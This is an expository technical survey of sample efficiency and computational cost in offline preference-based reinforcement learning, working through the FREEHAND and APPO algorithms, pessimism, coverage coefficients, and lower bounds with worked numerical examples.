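# Sample efficiency and computational cost in offline preference learning

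## Preference labels, unlabelled trajectories and two kinds of cost

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of steps. Someone must first write a formula for the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead marks the better of two recordings of behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward from many such comparisons. Engineers have applied the method to games, robots and language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

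In the offline version, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings and comparisons, and it can neither try out actions nor request more comparisons. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) justify this restriction because experiments in the real environment can be costly, and human feedback is both costly and slow to arrive. Anyone who wants to use such an algorithm has to consider how much stored data and how much computation it needs. The algorithms with the best proven guarantees on how much data they need rely on an optimisation step that nobody knows how to carry out efficiently in general.

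### Episodes, policies and two datasets

The usual mathematical model is an episodic Markov decision process. Each episode lasts $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. At step $h$ the agent observes a state $s_h$ and takes an action $a_h$, and the environment moves to a next state with probability $P^\star_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)$, which does not depend on earlier states or actions. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. A trajectory $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$ is the full record of an episode.

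Each step has a reward $r^\star_h(s_h,a_h)$ that the algorithm does not observe. The sum of these rewards over an episode is the return, $r^\star(\tau)$, and $R$ is an upper bound on it. The value $V^\pi_r$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return under the reward function $r$. Zhan and colleagues also allow rewards for a whole trajectory that do not split into steps, such as a metric's score for a finished text. The best policy may then need to depend on the entire history, not just the current state.

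The stored trajectories come from a reference policy $\mu$, the policy that ran the system while the data were logged. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) divide the data into two sets. The preference dataset holds $M$ pairs of trajectories, each with a label $y$ that records which one a person preferred. The trajectory dataset holds $N$ further pairs without labels. Every label requires a person's attention, while unlabelled trajectories are often a by-product of running the system, so a bound that combines $M$ and $N$ does not show how many labels are needed, which is what a practitioner would most like to know. Zhan and colleagues instead use a single set of labelled pairs, so a comparison with their bounds has to treat the size of that set as both $M$ and $N$.

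Unlabelled trajectories show how the environment behaves, but contain no information about what people like. An algorithm can use the observed transitions to fit a model $\hat P$ of the unknown dynamics $P^\star$. The trajectories also show which behaviour the logs contain, and this is equally important.

An algorithm succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it returns a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the target policy's value. The $\delta$ allows for an unlucky dataset. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, traces this standard definition to learning theory, where it is called "probably approximately correct". The sample complexity is the amount of data that suffices for given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

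### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from labels, one needs an assumption about how people produce them. The theory assumes that the probability of preferring $\tau^1$ to $\tau^0$ depends only on the difference in their returns:

$$\Pr(y=1)=\Phi\big(r^\star(\tau^1)-r^\star(\tau^0)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1, the link function. If $\Phi$ is the sigmoid $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, this is the Bradley–Terry model (also Bradley–Terry–Luce). Equal returns give a coin toss. An advantage of 1 gives the better trajectory a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and an advantage of 2 gives it 88%. When people rank more than two items at once, the Plackett–Luce model extends the same formula, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat both cases.

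Maximum likelihood estimation then picks, from a class $\mathcal R$ of candidate rewards, the one under which the recorded labels were most probable:

$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[y^m\log\Phi(\Delta_r^m)+(1-y^m)\log\Phi(-\Delta_r^m)\Big],\qquad \Delta_r^m=r(\tau^{m,1})-r(\tau^{m,0}).$$

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for rewards linear in known features, this is plain logistic regression on feature differences. Fitting the transition model follows the same principle, with observed next states in place of labels.

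The likelihood depends only on differences between returns. Adding 10 to the return of every trajectory does not change the probability of any label, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level. This does not affect the choice of policy, because the ranking of policies stays the same. It does affect the design of the algorithms, which can bound the error in estimating how much better a policy is than the reference policy, but not the error in estimating its absolute return.

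The shape of the link function has a large effect on how informative a label is. Suppose the fitted model gets the preference probability for some pair wrong by 0.02. How wrong can the return difference be? That depends on the slope of $\Phi$, and where the curve is flat, a small error in probability corresponds to a large error in return. The standard constant for this is

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\inf_{x\in[-R,R]}\Phi'(x)},$$

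and by the mean value theorem an error of $e$ in the probability means an error of at most $\kappa e$ in the return difference. The sigmoid has slope $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, which is smallest at the ends of the range, and there it gives $\kappa=e^{R}+2+e^{-R}$. For $R=1$ this comes to about 5.1, so the error of 0.02 turns into one of at most 0.10. For $R=5$ it is about 150, and for $R=10$ about 22,000. At that last value the better trajectory can win 99.995% of comparisons, and labels can hardly separate a large gap from an enormous one.

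The bounds on the number of labels from Zhan and colleagues and from Kang and Oh both contain $\kappa^2$, which is about 26 for $R=1$ and nearly half a billion for $R=10$. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=H$ and $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the horizon, so a bound that looks polynomial in $H$ may be exponential in $H$ through $\kappa$. This constant is a worst case, because it is calculated at the flattest point of the curve whether or not the recorded pairs lie there.

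### Why the most likely reward is a poor guide

Fitting $\hat r$ and then choosing the policy that maximises it can fail even in a task with only two possible trajectories. Let $R=1$, and let the true returns be 0.8 for trajectory A and 0.3 for trajectory B. The reference policy almost always produces A. Among 1,000 labelled pairs, 999 compare A with A, where the label is a coin toss and carries no information, and one compares A with B.

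Only that single label gives information about B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person wrongly picks B with probability 0.38. If they do, maximum likelihood sets the difference $\hat r(B)-\hat r(A)$ to $+1$, the largest value in the range, because the probability of that label rises with the difference. A greedy policy, which maximises the estimate, then chooses B and loses 0.5. The expected loss over the two possible labels is therefore 0.19, and a million more comparisons of A with A would not reduce it.

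This gets worse in larger problems. Among thousands of rarely seen trajectories, some will have inflated reward estimates by chance. A greedy policy picks the trajectory with the highest estimate, which tends to be one of these.

Pessimism is the standard remedy. The algorithm keeps a confidence set: every reward whose log-likelihood comes within some slack $\zeta$ of the best. It judges each policy by its value under the least favourable member of that set, always relative to the reference policy, and picks the policy that does best on this test:

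$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\big(V^\pi_r-V^\mu_r\big).$$

This is the max–min problem. If the transitions are unknown too, the minimum also runs over a confidence set of transition models.

In the example, the log-likelihoods of the differences $+1$ and $-1$ given one label are exactly 1 apart. With a slack of 1 or more, the difference between B and A can therefore still be anywhere from $-1$ to $+1$ after a single label. Measured against A, the worst case is $-1$ for B and 0 for A, so the pessimistic choice is A regardless of which one the label favours.

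If B had been the better trajectory by 0.5, the same reasoning would still have wrongly chosen A, because pessimism means forgoing gains that the data cannot support. More direct comparisons would fix this. With a slack of 3, roughly a hundred labels comparing A with B are enough, on average, to exclude every difference of zero or below from the confidence set, and the pessimistic choice then switches to B.

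Zhu and colleagues proved a general version for linear rewards and single-step decisions. They constructed problems on which the greedy policy for the maximum likelihood reward estimate stays at least 0.1 below the optimum in expectation, for every sample size above one. Under the same coverage assumption, the error of a pessimistic variant shrinks as $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons. The estimator is therefore sound, and the greedy policy fails because it ignores where the data are thin. In language-model training, a penalty for departing from a reference model serves a similar purpose, which Liu and colleagues explain as protection against a policy that exploits weaknesses of the reward model.

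### Measuring coverage

How much a pessimistic algorithm can achieve depends on how well the reference policy covers the target policy. Concentrability coefficients put a number on this. Write $d^\pi(\tau)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ produces trajectory $\tau$, and $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ for the probability that it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. For a target policy $\pi^\star$,

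$$C_{TR}=\sup_\tau\frac{d^{\pi^\star}(\tau)}{d^\mu(\tau)},\qquad C_{ST}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi^\star}(s,a)}{d_h^\mu(s,a)}.$$

The per-trajectory coefficient $C_{TR}$ measures how well the data cover whole trajectories of the target policy, while the per-step coefficient $C_{ST}$ measures only how well they cover its individual state–action pairs, which may come from different episodes. A value of 1 means perfect coverage. If the target policy always plays B in the example above, and $\mu$ produces B once in 2,000 trajectories, then $C_{TR}$ is 2,000.

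The coefficient for the transition model, $C_P$, compares errors instead of probabilities. For any candidate model $P_h$ of step $h$, take its average error on the state–action pairs that the target policy visits, and divide by its root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data:

$$C_P=\max_h\sup_{P_h}\frac{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^\star}}\big[\|P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)-P_h^\star(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[\|P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)-P_h^\star(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1^2\big]}}.$$

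Zhan and colleagues, who introduced this definition, show that $C_P$ never exceeds the corresponding per-step density ratio. It can be much smaller, because sparse data in the regions the target policy visits do little harm if every candidate that fits the data is also accurate there. They define a similar error ratio for rewards, and its square never exceeds $C_{TR}$ when the reference distribution is the one that produced the second trajectory of each pair.

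The gap between $C_{ST}$ and $C_{TR}$ can be exponential. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes a process with one state and two actions, where the reference policy picks at random and the target policy always picks the same action. The target policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to pick that action at each step, so $C_{ST}=2$ and, over $H$ steps, $C_{TR}=2^H$, which exceeds a million at 20 steps. Yet the problem is simple enough that a moderate dataset shows what each action does.

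Offline preference learning may not always need trajectory coverage. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, gave a guarantee for Bradley–Terry preferences that needs only per-step coverage. Their leading error term is $H^2\sqrt{C_{ST}/n}$ for $n$ labelled pairs, multiplied by constants for the shape of the preference curve. Kang and Oh's conclusion that trajectory coverage is essential therefore looks too broad. They based it on a proof by Zhan and colleagues that a small $C_{ST}$ does not suffice in their setting. For any constant above 1, some problems have $C_{ST}$ below that constant, yet no algorithm gets its error below a fixed level, however many pairs it has.

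The two theorems are consistent because their assumptions differ. In the lower bound, the two trajectories of a pair can come from different distributions, and only the first distribution counts towards coverage, whereas Ren and Xie draw both trajectories from the same policy. They also make the demanding assumption of completeness: for every candidate reward, the class of value functions contains the result of a one-step look-ahead from any of its members. The question is less clear without this assumption. Kang and Oh also draw both trajectories from one policy, so although their proof uses $C_{TR}$, the older lower bound does not show that it is unavoidable in their setting.

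### Few samples, many candidates

All these guarantees assume realizability, which means that the true reward belongs to the class the algorithm searches. If the algorithm also fits a transition model, the true transition model must belong to the class searched for it. Choosing large classes, such as neural networks, makes this assumption more plausible and requires only slightly more data. Jiang and Xie sketch the short calculation behind this for supervised learning, the prediction of labels from examples, before they turn to reinforcement learning. Fitting a reward to recorded comparisons is a supervised learning problem.

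Take one candidate reward and measure how often it predicts the wrong label on $M$ comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this observed error rate is off by more than $t$ by $2e^{-2Mt^2}$. With $|\mathcal R|$ candidates, the probability that at least one of the observed rates is off by that much is at most $|\mathcal R|$ times as large. Setting the product equal to $\delta$ and solving gives

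$$M=\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

The number of comparisons needed depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Suppose 100 yes-or-no switches specify a reward. The class then has $2^{100}$ members, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 69. For $t=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, a single candidate needs about 185 comparisons, and all $2^{100}$ together need about 3,650.

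A few thousand labels are enough to identify a good candidate, but an algorithm still has to find it among about $1.3\times10^{30}$ candidates. Checking them one after another at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

The same holds for infinite classes if the count is replaced by a covering or bracketing number, which is roughly the number of candidates distinguishable at a given resolution. For linear rewards with $d$ features, the logarithm of this number is about $d$, up to a logarithmic factor.

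None of this proves that learning must take a lot of computation. Logistic regression searches an infinite class and finishes quickly, because the problem's structure makes it unnecessary to check every candidate. The size of the class determines how long the most naive method takes, which is to check them all. Whether a faster method exists has to be worked out for each problem.

### What "intractable" can mean

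Papers on offline preference learning use several words for computational cost, and the claims behind them differ a great deal in strength.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of operations stays below a fixed power of the problem's size. Doubling the horizon $H$ from 20 to 40 multiplies $H^3$ by eight, while $2^H$ grows from about a million to about a trillion. Oracle efficiency is a weaker guarantee. An oracle-efficient algorithm makes a modest number of calls to a standard routine, such as an exact least-squares fit over the function class, and its analysis assumes that each call succeeds. With neural networks, success isn't assured, so the guarantee holds only if training goes well.

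An NP-hardness result applies to every algorithm for a problem. A fast algorithm that solved all instances would also solve many other problems quickly, including the satisfiability of logical formulas, for which researchers have found no fast algorithm in decades of work. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a result of this kind for ordinary reinforcement learning with linear optimal value functions. Polynomially many queries are enough to solve that problem, but no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

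*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) goes further, proving an exponential lower bound on running time for the same problem. The proof relies on the stronger assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms.

An exponential lower bound can also apply to the amount of data. Ren and Xie study tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the dataset records only whether each trajectory succeeded. They prove that any offline algorithm may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. The proof relies on no unproved assumption, and a faster computer would not reduce the number of trajectories needed. Such results also imply a computational lower bound, since reading $2^H$ trajectories takes at least $2^H$ operations. According to *Exploration is Harder than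 Prediction* (2024), most known computational lower bounds in reinforcement learning follow from data requirements in this way. These bounds are not evidence of a tradeoff between data and computation, which requires a problem where a modest dataset is enough but the computation is still infeasible.

In its informal sense, "computationally efficient" means that an algorithm works with gradient descent. Kang and Oh use the term this way for their algorithm, APPO. They acknowledge that its central optimisation is in general non-convex, so gradient methods may stop short of the best solution, but they argue that neural-network practitioners handle such problems well. This observation from experience is useful, but it does not bound the running time. "Intractable" is often used just as informally. Zhan and colleagues describe the planning step of their algorithm, FREEHAND, as "computationally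 hard in general" without citing a theorem.

In 2025, Kang and Oh described a trade-off between unlabelled data and computation. They compare APPO with FREEHAND, and their conference slides add Sim-OPRL, an algorithm from Pace and colleagues. They write that all three have the same bound on labelled pairs, while the two earlier methods, FREEHAND and Sim-OPRL, have tighter bounds on unlabelled trajectories but are computationally intractable with general function classes. In those bounds, halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ multiplies the unlabelled data by 4 for the earlier methods and by as much as 16 for APPO. These are upper bounds, so APPO might need fewer trajectories than its bound suggests. Similarly, "intractable" describes the optimisation that the earlier methods prescribe, and there may be a faster way to get the same guarantee.

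## FREEHAND: planning against every model the data allow

FREEHAND is based on the fact that a policy which does well under every reward compatible with the labels also does well under the true reward, provided the true reward is one of them. In the basic version, Zhan and colleagues treat the transition probabilities $P^\star$ as known, so only the reward is unknown.

FREEHAND applies the pessimistic rule described earlier to an arbitrary class of rewards. Write $\ell(r)$ for the log-likelihood of the recorded labels under a reward $r$, and $\hat r$ for the maximum likelihood reward. The confidence set is

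$$\hat{\mathcal R}=\{r\in\mathcal R:\ \ell(r)\ge\ell(\hat r)-\zeta\},$$

and the score of a policy is its worst-case advantage over the reference policy $\mu$:

$$L(\pi)=\min_{r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\big(V^\pi_r-V^\mu_r\big).$$

The algorithm returns the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest score. It searches over all policies, including those that use the entire history, because the reward may depend on the whole trajectory. This search is the computationally demanding step. Zhan and colleagues also sketch a practical version that replaces the constraint with a penalty, but their theorems do not cover it.

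### How much slack the set needs

The set must contain the true reward and otherwise be as narrow as possible. For a finite class, a slack of $\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)$ is enough.

For any candidate reward, the likelihood ratio is the probability it assigns to the recorded labels divided by the probability the true reward assigns to them. Averaged over the labels that people might have given, this ratio is 1, because the true probabilities cancel and the candidate's probabilities sum to 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds $|\mathcal R|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal R|$. By a union bound over all candidates, the probability that any candidate's log-likelihood exceeds the true reward's by more than $\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)$ is at most $\delta$. Since $\hat r$ is one of the candidates, the true reward stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$.

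For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues group the candidates into brackets. Each bracket is a pair of functions that bound a group's preference probabilities from below and above. With $n$ labelled pairs and brackets of width $1/n$, the upper function's probabilities sum to at most $1+1/n$, so the expected ratio is at most $(1+1/n)^n < e$. The argument therefore still holds with slightly larger slack.

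For the class of $2^{100}$ rewards from the earlier example and $\delta=0.05$, the slack is about 72. It does not grow with the number of labels, while the gap in log-likelihood between a bad candidate and the best fit does. Suppose the better trajectory in every pair has a reward higher by 1, so that it wins 73% of comparisons, and a candidate gives each trajectory a 50% chance of winning. The candidate then loses about 0.11 in log-likelihood per label on average, so it drops out of the set after about 650 labels.

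The rewards that remain are all fairly accurate on the data. Let $\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')=r(\tau)-r(\tau')$ be the difference in return that a reward $r$ assigns to a pair of trajectories. With high probability, every $r$ in the set satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(\Delta_{r^\star}-\Delta_r)^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{c\,\kappa^2\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $c$ is a numerical constant. Likelihood controls the error in preference probabilities, and $\kappa$ converts that into an error in returns. The bound applies to pairs like the recorded ones, and it covers only differences between returns.

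### Why the reference policy's value comes off

Maximising the worst-case value $\min_r V^\pi_r$ without subtracting anything can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose there are three possible trajectories, X, Y and Z. The reference policy produces X and Y with probability 1/2 each and never produces Z. The reward class contains only two candidates, and $r_1$ is the true reward.

| Trajectory | Return under $r_1$ | Return under $r_2$ | Worst return | Worst advantage over $\mu$ |
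|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.05 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.15 |

Both candidates put X ahead of Y by 0.1, so they assign the same probability to every label, and no amount of data removes either from the set. Z has the highest worst-case return, although it is actually the worst of the three, with a return 0.2 below X's. It ranks first only because $r_2$ places all returns at a lower level, and comparisons give no information about levels.

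The reference policy is worth 0.85 under $r_1$ and 0.15 under $r_2$. After subtracting these values, the overall levels of the two reward functions no longer matter, and X has the best worst case. Zhan and colleagues give the same reason for the subtraction. Cheng and colleagues had subtracted a reference value in 2022 in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, but rewards are observed in that setting, and they did it to get a robustness result.

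The subtraction also protects against choosing a policy worse than the one that collected the data. That reference policy has zero advantage over itself under every reward, so the highest score $L(\hat\pi)$ is at least zero. If the true reward is in the set, $\hat\pi$ is therefore at least as good as the reference policy, even with very few labels.

FREEHAND accepts any known distribution of trajectories as the reference, but Zhan and colleagues recommend the one that generated the data. In practice, an average over the recorded trajectories can replace the exact expectation under that distribution. This adds an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

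### The proof in four moves

Write $G_r(\pi)=V^\pi_r-V^\mu_r$ for the advantage of a policy over the reference policy under reward $r$.

1. With high probability, the true reward $r^\star$ lies in the confidence set.
2. A minimum over the set can then be no larger than the value at $r^\star$, so $L(\pi)\le G_{r^\star}(\pi)$ for every policy. In particular, $L(\hat\pi)$ is a lower bound on the true advantage of the returned policy.
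3. The returned policy maximises $L$, so $L(\hat\pi)\ge L(\pi^\star)$ for any target policy $\pi^\star$.
4. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the set that is least favourable to the target policy, so that $L(\pi^\star)=G_{\tilde r}(\pi^\star)$. Together these facts give

$$V^{\pi^\star}_{r^\star}-V^{\hat\pi}_{r^\star}
=G_{r^\star}(\pi^\star)-G_{r^\star}(\hat\pi)
\le G_{r^\star}(\pi^\star)-L(\hat\pi)
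\le G_{r^\star}(\pi^\star)-G_{\tilde r}(\pi^\star).$$

The right-hand side is the error of a single reward, $\tilde r$, along the target policy, where the data are assumed to be good. The returned policy $\hat\pi$ does not appear in it. In the example with X, Y and Z, the two candidates agree on the advantage of X, so the right-hand side is zero and FREEHAND's policy is no worse than the target policy.

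A greedy policy has no such protection, because its loss also includes the error of $\hat r$ on its own trajectories, which the data may well not cover.

Because the returned policy depends on the data, a proof often has to show first that the algorithm's estimates are accurate for every policy it might return. This takes a union bound over policies, which can greatly increase the number of samples the proof requires. In a problem with two states, two actions and 20 steps, a deterministic policy that uses the whole history has to fix an action for each of 2,097,150 possible sequences of states. There are $2^{2{,}097{,}150}$ such policies. The natural logarithm of this number is about 1.45 million, compared with 69 for the class of $2^{100}$ rewards.

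FREEHAND's proof needs no union bound over policies. Its only random event is that the confidence set of rewards has the properties the proof needs. When it does, the inequality in the second move holds for all policies at once by the definition of a minimum. The sample bound therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of rewards but does not depend on the number of policies. The error shrinks at the usual statistical rate of $1/\sqrt n$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs.

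The max–min step is hard to replace because the third move needs a policy that maximises the worst case. If an optimiser stops at a policy that scores below the maximum, the difference is added to the bound.

### The price in labels

The remaining task is to convert a small error on the data into a small error along the target policy. Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient for this,

$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi^\star,\,\tau'\sim\mu}\big[\Delta_{r^\star}(\tau,\tau')-\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(\Delta_{r^\star}-\Delta_r)^2\big]}}\right\},$$

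and their Theorem 1 follows immediately. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V^{\pi^\star}_{r^\star}-V^{\hat\pi}_{r^\star}\ \le\ C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ shows that the method needs on the order of $C_r^2\kappa^2\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ labelled pairs. The logarithm accounts for the size of the reward class and the confidence level, and $\kappa^2$ accounts for the flat parts of the preference curve. For infinite classes, the bracketing number at resolution $1/n$ replaces $|\mathcal R|$.

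The factor $C_r^2$ accounts for the difference between the target policy and the data. It reaches its upper limit of $C_{TR}$ if the class contains every function of a trajectory, because then nothing links the reward of a rare trajectory to the rewards of common ones. It can be far smaller in a more structured class. For linear rewards, it reduces to a condition number, and the theorem recovers the bound of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

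The algorithm does not need to know the target policy, because the same $\hat\pi$ satisfies the inequality for every target, each with its own $C_r$. If the data do not cover the optimal policy, the guarantee is still useful for a slightly worse policy that they do cover.

### When the transitions are unknown too

FREEHAND-transition extends the algorithm to an unknown environment. For each step $h$, it fits a transition model to the recorded next states by maximum likelihood and keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within order $\ln(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)$ of the maximum, where $\mathcal P$ is the class of candidate models for one step. The factor $H$ ensures that the true model is in the set at all steps simultaneously. The algorithm builds a confidence set for the unknown distribution of initial states in the same way.

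Planning now takes the worst case over both kinds of model. Let $V^\pi_{r,P}$ be the value of a policy under reward $r$ and transitions $P$. The algorithm returns

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\hat{\mathcal R},\ P\in\hat{\mathcal P}}\big(V^\pi_{r,P}-V^\mu_{r,P^\star}\big).$$

The reference policy's value keeps the true transitions $P^\star$, since an average over recorded trajectories estimates it without any model.

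The four moves still apply, with a least favourable pair $(\tilde r,\tilde P)$ in place of $\tilde r$. The error along the target policy now has an additional term, $V^{\pi^\star}_{\tilde r,P^\star}-V^{\pi^\star}_{\tilde r,\tilde P}$, which is the change in value when $\tilde P$ replaces the true transitions $P^\star$. Zhan and colleagues bound this term by replacing the transitions one step at a time, starting with the last.

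Consider the replacement at step $h$. All earlier steps still follow the true environment, so the target policy arrives at the state–action pairs that it really visits. The two models then disagree about the next state, and whatever happens afterwards is worth at most $R$. The change in value is thus at most $R$ times the average distance between the two models on those pairs, and the coefficient $C_P$ relates that distance to the error on the data. Adding up the $H$ replacements gives the transition part of Theorem 4:

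$$V^{\pi^\star}-V^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}\ +\ H R\,C_P\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The factor $HR$ allows for mistakes at all $H$ steps, each large enough to lose the entire return. Neither $\kappa$ nor $C_{TR}$ appears in the transition part, because next states are observed directly and each step has its own model. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory.

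The per-step density ratio bounds $C_P^2$ as well as $C_P$, which slightly sharpens the earlier bound. This holds because, by Jensen's inequality, the average error on the target's state–action pairs is at most the root-mean-square error there. Since the sample bound contains $C_P^2$, it grows at most linearly with the density ratio, rather than quadratically.

The protection against returning a policy worse than the reference policy becomes weaker. A wrong transition model can make the reference policy look worse than its recorded average, so the reference policy's score may be negative. The returned policy can then be worse than the reference policy, but by at most the transition error.

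### Separate counts for labelled and unlabelled data

Theorem 4 has a single $n$ for its one labelled dataset, whereas Kang and Oh count labelled and unlabelled data separately. They state that FREEHAND-transition needs on the order of

$$N=\frac{C_P^2R^2H^2\ln(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

unlabelled trajectories. This is their reading of the theorem, not a statement in the original paper, but it is sound. Fitting the transition models uses only states, actions and next states, and the proof bounds the two errors separately. One can therefore put $M$ in the reward term and $N$ in the transition term and require each to be at most $\varepsilon/2$. Kang and Oh do describe $C_P$ as a trajectory coefficient, although its definition compares state–action pairs at a single step.

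The label count grows much faster with the range of returns than the unlabelled count does. With $H=20$ and $C_r^2=C_P^2=2$, and leaving out the logarithms and the common $1/\varepsilon^2$, the factor for $R=1$ is about 52 for labels and 800 for unlabelled trajectories. For $R=10$, the factors are nearly a billion and 80,000. When episodes are long and returns are large, the bounds therefore call for far more labels than unlabelled trajectories.

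Kang and Oh claim that APPO matches FREEHAND-transition's label count. The two counts do depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$ in the same way, but APPO's bound contains $C_{TR}^2$, while FREEHAND-transition's contains $C_r^2$, which is at most $C_{TR}$. If $C_{TR}$ is 2,000, then $C_{TR}^2$ is at least 2,000 times as large as $C_r^2$. Kang and Oh add that their analysis also works with an error ratio similar to $C_r$, which could narrow the gap.

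### How much of the bound is necessary

Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds to show that the dependence on trajectory coverage is not an artifact of their proof. Their Proposition 2 states that $C_{TR}$ can be as large as $C_{ST}^H$, as it is in the one-state process described earlier. The construction in their appendix is more extreme, since the data never contain one of the target policy's trajectories and $C_{TR}$ is therefore infinite.

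Theorem 2 is the lower bound for per-step coverage mentioned earlier, and it holds even if the reward is a sum over steps. A two-step version shows why such coverage can fail. There is one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. Half of the recorded trajectories are $ab$ and half are $ba$. One candidate reward gives 1 for each $a$ and 0 for each $b$, and the other does the reverse.

Every recorded trajectory has a return of exactly 1 under both candidate rewards, so every label is a coin toss and no amount of data can distinguish the two. The best return under either reward is 2, from playing $aa$ under one and $bb$ under the other. Any policy's returns under the two rewards add up to 2, so its losses relative to the best policies also add up to 2, and every algorithm loses at least 1 under one of the rewards. Yet $C_{ST}$ is only 2, because each action makes up half of the data at each step.

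The proof draws both trajectories of a pair from the same distribution, so allowing two different distributions cannot explain why its result differs from the positive results for per-step coverage. The difficulty comes from the correlation between the two actions, which no policy that looks only at the current state could produce. Such a policy would choose the two actions independently. If it played each action half the time, it would produce $aa$ in a quarter of the episodes and $bb$ in another quarter, and comparisons between those would quickly identify the right reward.

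Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this makes a real difference. They assume that a single policy of this memoryless kind collected the data and that rewards add up over steps. If a learner then fits a reward to the total returns of $n$ trajectories, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the fitted reward misjudges the value of a policy by at most the order of

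$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{ST}\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

They extend the result to Bradley–Terry preferences. Their main lemma bounds an error along one policy by the error on data from another, and FREEHAND's proof ends with the same step. Under their assumptions, a factor of order $H^3C_{ST}$ should therefore be able to replace $C_r^2$ in Theorem 1. For the one-state process with $C_{ST}=2$ and 20 steps, $H^3C_{ST}$ is 16,000, while $C_{TR}$ exceeds a million.

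Theorem 3 concerns the rate of learning. Zhan and colleagues show that for any $C>1$ there are problems with $C_{TR}\le C$ on which every algorithm has an expected loss of at least the order of

$$\min\Big\{C-1,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{C-1}{n}}\Big\}.$$

For $C\ge2$, the lower-bound construction uses data with only two trajectories. One consists entirely of the first action and has probability $1/C$, and the other consists entirely of the second action. The rare trajectory is either slightly better or slightly worse than the common one, by some amount $x$. Only pairs that contain both trajectories are informative, and they make up at most a fraction $2/C$ of the data. It takes about $1/x^2$ informative labels to tell which trajectory is better, so a learner needs on the order of $C/x^2$ pairs. FREEHAND's upper bound has the same dependence on $C_{TR}$ and $n$ once $n$ is large.

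This instance cannot show that the relevant coefficient is $C_{TR}$ rather than $C_{ST}$. The first action has probability $1/C$ at every step, so both coefficients equal $C$. They differ in a variant where the reference policy picks each of the two actions with equal probability and a single sequence out of $2^H$ has a slightly higher or lower return than all the others. Then $C_{ST}=2$, but with 20 steps only about one pair in 500,000 contains the special sequence, and the labels on all other pairs are random, with either outcome equally likely. The number of labels must grow with $C_{TR}$ here, even though a memoryless policy collected the data, because the reward is not a sum of per-step rewards. FREEHAND allows such rewards, so its dependence on $C_{TR}$ is unavoidable in the general setting that Zhan and colleagues chose.

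Whether the label bound also needs the factors $\kappa^2$ and $\ln|\mathcal R|$ remains open. The instance for Theorem 3 does not show that they are necessary, because it contains only two candidate rewards, and their returns differ so little that the preference curve is never flat.

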